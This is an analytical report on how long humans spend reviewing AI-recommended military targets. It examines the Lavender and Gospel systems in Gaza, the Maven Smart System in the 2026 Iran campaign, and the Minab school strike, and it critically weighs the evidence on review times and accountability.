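# Seconds of human review per AI-recommended target, and what they imply for accountability

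## What does "seconds of review per target" measure?

Military targeting is the process of choosing what or whom to attack and matching a weapon or other response to each target. Until recently, people did nearly all of the searching. Analysts watched drone video, read intercepted messages and proposed targets to a commander. Many armed forces now give part of that work to decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets or actions to the people who make the formal decision. The United States has developed such systems since 2017 under Project Maven, and Israel has reportedly used systems of this kind in Gaza.

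Officials who defend these systems say that a human approves every target. Critics respond by citing how little time approval takes, most often the 20 seconds that the magazine +972 reported in 2024 for approvals in Gaza. How alarming this figure is depends on how much of the human review it covers. Twenty seconds could be the final check of a target that a dozen people had studied for a week, or all the human attention the target ever got.

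### From detection to strike

The outline of the US targeting procedure is public. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the result. The phases overlap and repeat. A hypothetical target, an ammunition depot on the edge of a town, shows who looks at what.

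A drone or satellite first captures images of the depot. In the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, a computer-vision model scans the images and puts a labeled yellow box around the depot on an analyst's screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, human analysts remain responsible for validating these labels, and the interface lets them do so quickly. This stage therefore already includes one narrow human check, of whether the label fits the object in the box.

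If analysts think the depot is worth pursuing, they open an electronic folder on it. The depot is now a nomination, a proposed target awaiting approval. The analysts add its location, its function and the points a weapon should hit. Intelligence agencies may then vet the target by checking that the building does what the analysts believe it does. The Joint Chiefs make vetting optional and reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or with possible civilian uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies.

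Validation is the legal and policy check. A board or similar body confirms that attacking the depot would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire. Military lawyers contribute, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists them among the specialists targeting requires. Trained staff also estimate how much each weapon under consideration would harm civilians and their property. If the estimate exceeds the limits for the region, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. Otherwise the depot joins a prioritised list, which the commander approves, amends or rejects. Crews plan the mission and confirm the identification before they fire, and analysts assess the damage afterwards.

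Militaries can now use AI in nearly all of these steps. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists tools for combining intelligence, spotting and tracking objects, ranking courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage, assessing strikes and reviewing civilian harm. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that can search documents, photos and social media posts for signs of civilians. There is too much of this material for staff to review by hand at the speed of targeting.

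A tool like that may well catch things people would miss. But it also lets one vendor's software both nominate a target and supply the evidence a reviewer uses to check the nomination. Independent verification needs evidence that the recommending system did not produce or rely on, so a reviewer who looks again at the drone image the model labelled is not verifying the target independently.

The US rules have changed since 2018. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished edition of the joint doctrine in April 2026. Under the new edition, AI could start some steps while a human supervises, whereas the earlier rules required a human to start each action. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The Air Force revised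 its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026, adding requirements on mitigating civilian harm (U.S. Air Force, *Doctrine Quarterly*, 2026).

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems partly by the stage of targeting at which people use them. Autonomous weapons operate only during execution, while decision-support systems can contribute at every stage from the first target lists to the damage assessment.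 If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system hurts nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

Autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems in whether a human makes the decision, not in whether they use AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that air-defence systems running simple rule-based software can be autonomous weapons, and that a decision-support system is not one where there is a human decision-maker. Some equipment can be switched between the two categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot missile system, where the operator decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, but the system engages it without the operator in "auto-fire" mode.

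US policy doesn't require a "human in the loop" either. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement a myth. The phrase comes from academic debate and, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains, roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons.

Decision-support systems depend heavily on the human decision, but the definitions set no minimum time or attention for it. On paper, the software is still a decision-support system even if the person approves each nomination in one second. Some in Washington want to close this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software chain that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right, and reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A House defence bill would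 extend the directive to mission planning because of concern about AI-generated target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The usual worry about human reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can reduce the human to a "passive approver". In the depot example, a reviewer might accept the label "ammunition depot" on what is really a grain store, or might never look for the clinic next door because the screen shows no marker there. More seconds give the reviewer a chance to check but don't ensure that they will, and psychologists have tested by experiment whether people take that chance.

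### Four quantities that reports confuse

Suppose that an analyst spends 40 minutes building the depot's folder. Five members of the validation board give it three minutes each, a lawyer ten minutes, a specialist in collateral damage half an hour, and the commander 20 seconds. The strike comes three days after the first detection, on a day when the force carries out 300 strikes in 24 hours. Someone could then quote any of these figures, and all would be accurate:

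| Quantity | Figure for the depot |
|---|---|
| One reviewer's time (here the commander's) | 20 seconds |
| Total working time of everyone who handled the target | 95 minutes 20 seconds |
| Time from detection to strike | 3 days |
| Strike interval (clock time divided by the number of strikes) | 288 seconds |

Review time is the working time people spend checking one nomination, measured in person-seconds. For the depot it comes to 3,320 person-seconds, or a little over 55 minutes. This total excludes the analyst's 40 minutes, because assembling the case for a target is different work from checking it.

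The strike interval is the easiest to misread, because it usually comes out in seconds and looks like the time someone spent reviewing each target. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets for the first day of the US war in Iran, which is one every 86 seconds or less. But 42 people reviewing around the clock could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets, and a force that reviewed none of them could have had the same interval. Strike counts also leave out the nominations that reviewers rejected, which take time to review too.

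The time from detection to strike can also be misleading as a measure of review. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who face a "loop" of under 90 seconds with an AI-written recommendation. That loop must include software processing and message passing as well as the decision, so any one person has less than 90 seconds to review the target after detection, though several people working at once could together spend more than 90 person-seconds. For a slow target such as the depot, the time from detection to strike is even less informative, since most of the three days was probably spent waiting.

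### Average available review time

Where nobody has published review times, an outsider can still work out how much time the reviewers could have had on average:

t = (reviewers × hours × 3,600 × share of time spent reviewing) / nominations

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds, and the share of time spent reviewing excludes briefings, breaks and other duties. For example, a hypothetical team of 10 reviewers might receive 600 nominations in an 8-hour shift and spend 75% of the shift reviewing. The team has 10 × 8 × 3,600 × 0.75 = 216,000 person-seconds for review, or 360 seconds (six minutes) per nomination. Its review throughput, the number of nominations it decides on per hour, is 75. If the rules require two people to review every nomination, each has an average of three minutes per nomination.

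An average of six minutes per nomination can describe very different days. The team might spend six minutes on every nomination. Or it might approve 540 of them in 20 seconds each, using 10,800 person-seconds, and spend the remaining 205,200 on the other 60, at 57 minutes each. The second approach may be sensible if reviewers decided plain cases quickly and spent longer on doubtful ones, but it may be a disaster if the 540 included nominations that needed longer review. Anyone judging the team would therefore need to know the spread of review times and the rule reviewers used to sort the cases.

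The inputs also need care, especially the share of time spent on review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such software, people spent about 3% of their time analysing data and 97% gathering it. Cukor was talking about analysts in general, but if the ten invented reviewers split their time that way, their six minutes would shrink to about 14 seconds. Software that gathers the data can therefore lengthen review without adding staff.

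It can also tempt a force to cut staff. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023–2024 in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. At equal output and equal hours, the working time per target would have fallen about a hundredfold. Much of the time saved was presumably data-gathering, but if analysis took even 3% of the old cell's time, that was the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts, three times the size of the new cell. The comparison is rough because the two settings differ, but it makes it hard to accept, on the staffing figure alone, CSIS's assurance that the system speeds up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, and CSIS gives no error rate.

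The number of nominations can also depend on which stage is counted. In US practice, analysts first nominate objects for development, and commands later nominate validated targets for the strike list. The later list is shorter, so dividing total review time by it overstates the time spent on each candidate if the same reviewers also screened the early ones.

### What may lie behind a short final approval

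The depot was a planned target, meaning that people knew of it in advance and scheduled an attack. The Joint Chiefs distinguish planned targets from targets of opportunity, which are either known targets that nobody selected for the current cycle or unexpected ones. The Air Force warns against equating planned targets with fixed ones and targets of opportunity with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and analysts may discover a building too late to include it in the plan.

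During execution, both kinds of target go through the same steps, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs write, these steps "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". Twenty seconds may be enough for a commander to see that the depot is on the approved list and that nothing has changed. For an unexpected target, the validation, collateral damage estimate and approval all have to happen in the "target" step, which the Joint Chiefs acknowledge can be time-consuming. They hold such targets to the same general standards of diligence but accept that staff may know them in less detail, and they allow for a "much abbreviated" approval where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons. For an unexpected target, twenty seconds of review could be most of the checking that anyone does.

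Extensive earlier work on a target helps only if it was sound and is still current. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual on target development, which warns that failures of diligence at that stage can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions". If a depot closed last year and the target folder still lists it as active, a commander who reads only the folder will not discover the closure in either 20 seconds or 20 minutes. The Joint Chiefs therefore want staff to check during execution that planned targets still matter and that their locations are accurate.

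Blanchard and Bruun observe that decision-support systems can move some targeting decisions, such as which general types of target to look for, back to the design and development of the software. When a machine nominates the target, the long work before a quick approval may therefore have gone into the model, and nobody may have studied the particular building or person before the nomination reached the reviewer.

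## What is known about the 20-second reviews in Gaza?

The 20-second figure comes from one Israeli intelligence officer, identified only as B. in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, published this investigation on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It quotes B. and five other anonymous officers on an AI-based system that marked people in Gaza as targets for assassination. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

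The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same six officers' accounts, which the newspaper received before publication, so it does not independently confirm the 20-second figure. Abraham attributes both that figure and the remark that "the machine did it coldly" to B., while the Guardian attributes the figure to "another Lavender user". In both versions, only one person supplied the number. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up from the same month, instead attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. More than one officer did describe the check made in those 20 seconds, so the check itself is better supported than its reported length.

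### How Lavender marked people

Israel had not routinely tracked junior members of Hamas's military wing before the war. Lavender was meant to find them, along with members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. According to Abraham's sources, the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for them in other people. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a system much like Lavender and gives examples of such characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

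Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely technique as "positive unlabeled learning", based on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI and data science. Programmers label the examples they feel sure of, here suspected militants, and leave everyone else unlabelled. The unlabelled group contains both civilians and militants nobody has found yet. Because there is no list of confirmed civilians to compare the software's results with, someone has to check a sample by hand to count its mistakes.

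Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time, which is where the reported 10% error rate comes from. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the software had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

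The officers also knew what kinds of errors Lavender made. It sometimes marked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. One source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

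Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B. called this the peak and said the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. On days when targets ran short, officers lowered the threshold. A broader definition sometimes included police officers and civil defence staff.

### What the officer checked in 20 seconds

B. told Abraham that the check was to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. described listening for a male or female voice, and doing dozens of these checks a day with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

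By B.'s fuller account, the 20-second review came before the estimate of civilian harm, since a man who passed it could be bombed "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Abraham's introduction makes the review sound like a commander's final approval, because it says the officer spent the 20 seconds "before authorizing a bombing". The equivalent step in the ammunition depot example is vetting, but analysts had already researched the depot by then. By this account, only software had assessed the people B. was approving.

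The later steps could stop a strike, but they could not correct a mistake about who the person was. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a repost of Abraham's article, gives the officers' description of these steps. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked person entered the family home. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside by reducing the number of pre-war residents by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left, so a house of ten in a supposedly half-empty neighbourhood counted as five. Officers compared the estimate with a fixed limit, which two sources put at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the early weeks.

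The army also did not always confirm that the target was still there. In one case a source recalled, a man was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed his house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. The sources said that after strikes on junior militants, the army also skipped its usual assessment of who had died, which removed the main chance of discovering such errors.

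Checking only that a target was male could at best catch women whom Lavender had marked, and none of the men it had marked wrongly. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The voice on the phone would then be male, so an officer who listened for ten minutes would be no more likely to catch the mistake than one who listened for 20 seconds.

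B.'s workload also makes it doubtful that the queue forced such short checks. Sixty 20-second checks take 20 minutes. At five minutes each, they would take five hours, which is heavy but possible. B. may have had other duties, and described superiors shouting for more targets. But B. explained the short checks mainly by the belief that Lavender was usually right, and another officer said that a junior militant did not merit the manpower. On this evidence, the short checks were at least partly a policy, so adding reviewers would not necessarily make them longer.

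### The Gospel and its review times

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Human Rights Watch lists the system's reported targets as military sites (including tunnels), the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that Israel reportedly attacked for the psychological effect on the population. The organisation found less information about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender works.

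The Washington Post described the process in a late 2024 investigation. The Gospel combines predictions from hundreds of algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. An intelligence analyst vets its recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

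Journalists have written a lot about the Gospel's speed but little about how long people spend reviewing its output. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said it had selected many of them with AI. The historian Adam Raz told the Post that at the height of the bombing the military hit about two targets a minute. That works out to about 30 seconds between strikes, which is close to B.'s 20 seconds but doesn't measure review time.

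The Post reported that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. This is the closest available figure for the Gospel's review time, but it covers the Gospel and Lavender together. B.'s 20 seconds does not apply to the Gospel, because B. was describing a check on people.

### The Israeli military's replies

The Israeli military (IDF) denied the central claims in a statement to the Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that it had no AI system for identifying "terrorist operatives" or predicting who might be one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for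 attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. It told Abraham much the same, calling the software "auxiliary tools" for officers.

The IDF (2024) gave more detail in a statement of 18 June 2024, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. It says that a trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under this process, neither the Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF accepts that the Gospel "suggests" objects for an analyst to research, but it says that Lavender only organises and connects existing information about operatives. It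 calls the claim that the systems select targets autonomously "completely false".

Some of what the IDF says does not contradict the officers. Abraham never claimed that the software launched strikes by itself, and Human Rights Watch agrees that the tools are not autonomous weapons. The IDF also mostly describes what its procedures require, whereas B. described what officers did. An army can require analysts to examine every target and still relax that rule, officially or otherwise, in the first weeks of a war. The IDF does not say in either statement how long an examination takes or how many nominations its analysts reject.

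The independent examination the IDF describes is also weaker than it sounds. An analyst reviewing a suggestion from the Gospel considers the sources behind it, and additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Rereading the intelligence that the software used may help the analyst notice errors in the software's analysis, but if the intelligence itself is wrong, the analyst is likely to repeat the error. Independent verification would require evidence from other sources, and under the published procedure the analyst decides whether to look for any.

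The military's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In the 2023 presentation, the Unit 8200 officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. According to Abraham, who obtained footage, the officer said "we rank the results and determine the threshold" and stressed that people make the final decisions. The officer did not call the tool Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. Either way, the IDF had a system of the kind it later denied using. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military also acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

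### What later reporting changed

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military was using a tool that did what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but it could not confirm other technical details or document when and where the military used the various systems. In May 2024, its researchers found population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently posted by mistake. The figures matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not establish for certain what they were for, but they fit the officers' account of software that estimated civilian harm by starting with the number of pre-war residents and subtracting those who had left.

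The Washington Post's investigation is the most useful check on Abraham's because its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained their own documents. Three people confirmed that Lavender scored individuals. The Post dates the program to 2020, whereas Abraham had written that the army developed it for the current war. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. At the start of the war, the requirement for Lavender's predictions fell from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions.

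Another person told the Post that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This supports the most important part of B.'s account, but both publications kept their sources anonymous, so some of the same people may have spoken to both. The Post's range of three minutes to five hours makes it unlikely that 20 seconds was the normal review time throughout the war. Practice evidently differed between units and periods, and B.'s figure may be for one step and the Post's for an analyst's entire vetting.

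Under the procedures that the IDF describes, other specialists and a commander should still have considered the intelligence on each target after B.'s step and before a strike. If they did, the total review took longer than 20 seconds, but it may have added little to the check of the target's identity if they did not examine that intelligence closely. The Post found that reports to senior commanders did not state whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so commanders who wanted to examine the machine's nominations more closely could not tell which ones they were.

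How long the male-only check lasted is also uncertain. E., an officer Abraham interviewed, said in the excerpt carried by Transcend Media Service that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the sources dated the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. If both dates were exact, the approval would have come just as the strikes it was meant to speed up were ending. Another officer recalled that "tens of thousands" of marked people were added to the tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. These accounts cannot all be right, and the number of people who received a 20-second review depends on which is correct.

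### What the numbers add up to

If officers reviewed each of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak once, for 20 seconds, the reviews would have taken about 206 person-hours. This assumes that B.'s pace was typical. Some people may have received no individual review, since B. also said of the marked houses that "we didn't go through them one by one". The total number of people ever marked could also have been higher than 37,000, because people moved on and off the list as the threshold changed.

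The Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the targeting centre around the clock in the early days of the war. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 2,400 person-hours daily. Reviewing all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours, less than a tenth of one day's work. Over two weeks they had 33,600 person-hours, enough to spend about 54 minutes on each person. These soldiers had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, but if they had spent only a quarter of their time on Lavender's list, the average would still have been more than 13 minutes.

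The other common calculation multiplies the 37,000 by the 10% error rate to get 3,700 people wrongly marked. This assumes the sample was representative of the whole list, which it may not have been. Even a random sample would leave uncertainty. If staff had checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% margin would put the true number between roughly 2,400 and 5,000. A bigger problem is that staff may have drawn the sample when the threshold was high, and the list may have peaked after officers lowered it. In that case, the error rate at the peak was probably above 10%.

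The size of Hamas's military wing also gives reason to doubt that the list was 90% right at its peak. The Guardian gives pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members, but 90% of the 37,000 people listed is 33,300. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for some or all of the difference, and the estimates are rough. Even so, Lavender would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, including many Israel had never tracked. It seems more likely that whoever checked the sample used a looser definition of a correct identification, such as affiliation with Hamas, or that accuracy fell as the list grew.

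The estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked, even if accurate, does not measure how many were wrongly killed, because the military did not attack everyone on the list and some strikes missed their targets. It also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on homes, including strikes on people whom Lavender had identified correctly.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
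|---|---|---|
| The military had software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants | Unit 8200 presentation, plus sources of Abraham and The Washington Post | Documented for 2021, though the IDF denies using such a system |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's officers | Testimony; the IDF denies that it was a list of people to attack |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | Officers' account of an internal sample | Testimony about an unpublished document |
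| A review took 20 seconds | B. | Testimony of one person about his own work |
| At times the only check was that the target was male | Abraham's officers and another person who spoke to The Washington Post | Testimony in two investigations; disputed by the IDF |
| Analysts must examine every target independently | IDF statements | Documented as official policy; compliance disputed |

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar point to The National (2024) and added that if things were going wrong, the fault lay with the rules people had set, not with malfunctioning machines. The testimony is largely consistent with his view. The officers said that their superiors knew the software's error rate,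 and that a rule required reviewers to check for something other than those errors.

The 20-second figure is the best-known part of the story but among the least well supported. The claim that analysts checked only whether a target was male has better support and is more damaging if true, because such a check would have let through every civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The IDF could answer this claim with records of what its analysts checked in October and November 2023 and how many nominations they rejected, but its published replies include neither.

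## How much review did targets get in the US campaign in Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, has not published how long people spent reviewing each target. No officer has publicly described the review process in as much detail as B. did for Gaza. The public evidence covers how the software moves a target towards a strike, how fast its backers say it works, and how US missiles came to hit a primary school in Minab.

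### From sensor data to an approved strike

Maven brings together data that analysts used to collect from separate systems. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. After an analyst checks what the computer-vision models detected, a user can select an object. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the software also sends the request up the chain of command for approval. After approval, the user can order the strike, watch it on the sensor feeds and store the damage assessment.

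Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Much of the time Maven saves is therefore clerical, and cutting it need not reduce review. But each transfer between systems may also have put the target in front of another person who might have noticed a mistake.

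Maven also includes language models, which answer analysts' questions in plain English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign, in which case a reviewer may have been the first person to consider some of them. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers, which would have given officers at least some opportunity to research a site before anyone proposed attacking it.

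The software's accuracy at recognising objects is also uncertain. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and showed it falling below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old, and CSIS reports dramatic improvement since the 2023–2024 exercises. They also measure only object recognition. A model can correctly label a building, and an analyst can correctly confirm the label, without either establishing whether the people inside are sailors or schoolchildren.

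### Where the speed claims come from

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency, that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000, comes from Probasco's study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Her team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco wanted to explain how the Army had built the system, and she left out details of its use because it was still in operation. She does not define "performance". An exercise on a firing range cannot show how often the cell would have mistaken a school for a naval base.

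Probasco also reports that the Army hoped firing units would make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour, by which she means both choosing and dismissing targets. She does not report that anyone has reached that rate of review. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps in 2020, used elements of Maven again after he became head of Central Command, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

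In Manson's book, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, says that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Computer vision would take a force from just under 100 targets a day to about 1,000, and adding language models could take it to 5,000. The first day in Iran was consistent with the 1,000 figure. The total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

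| Figure | What it counts | Average pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour (Army goal) | Targets chosen or dismissed | One every 3.6 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day (potential, from Manson's account) | Targeting output | One every 17 seconds |
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran | Targets struck | One every 86 seconds or less |
| 13,000 targets in the first month in Iran | Targets struck | One about every 3 minutes |

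The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would leave 3.6 seconds between decisions. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, they would have 72 person-seconds for each decision. If two of them had to check every target, each would have 36 seconds to do it. Several firing units with their own staff would have more time. The hypothetical ammunition depot received 3,320 person-seconds of review, and giving every decision that much would take about 920 reviewers working without a break. A cell of 20 could meet the goal only if nearly all the decisions were easy or other people had already done most of the checking.

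The strike intervals in Iran are even weaker evidence of how much review targets got, because the number of reviewers and the amount of work they did before the war are not public. Suppose 100 people had spent 12 hours a day for five days checking the first 1,000 targets. Each target would have received six hours of review. If 20 people had done it in one 12-hour day, each target would have received about 14 minutes. The strikes on 28 February could have been the same in either case. The longer average interval over the month may reflect a shortage of targets rather than more careful review. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

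Cooper has come closest to giving an official figure. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement of 11 March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions but that AI could turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He did not say which processes, and approving a strike in seconds would be more remarkable than searching a library of images that quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gave no number either.

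Bloomberg published a more specific account in September 2026, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the Minab strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account: staff using Maven cut the time they took to build and vet proposed target lists from hours to minutes. This is the best available indication of review time in Iran, but it is not an official figure. It combines the time spent assembling the case for targets with the time spent checking it, and does not include how many people were working at once.

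### The strike on the school at Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on the first day of the war. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once been part of the military compound. Satellite images, social media posts and videos assembled by The New York Times indicate a precision strike on the school around the same time as the attacks on the base. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, although officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

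Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children, and notes other counts of up to 175. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, of 168 children and 14 adults. The conflict research group Airwars spent months searching open sources and published the victims' names and ages, as it describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Its record is therefore the easiest for others to check, and it supports a toll of more than 100 schoolchildren.

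US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2017, however, walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the correction never reached the people who needed it.

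Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026, that the databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the mistake.

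Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's officials, and it did not flag the Minab record. This is a less obvious form of automation bias. The staff may have taken the lack of a flag to mean the record was sound, rather than accepting a false statement from the software. It is not clear how this fits with Cohen's account. Maven may not have displayed the warnings in the databases, or the staff who relied on Maven may not have been the people who overrode the warnings.

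Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and flag errors human reviewers missed. Erfan sees these functions as fixing exactly the gap investigators had identified. Palantir's defence can still be true, because software is not malfunctioning when it doesn't do something it wasn't built to do. But in that case some of the staff misunderstood what their main tool checked, and either the company or the military should have told them.

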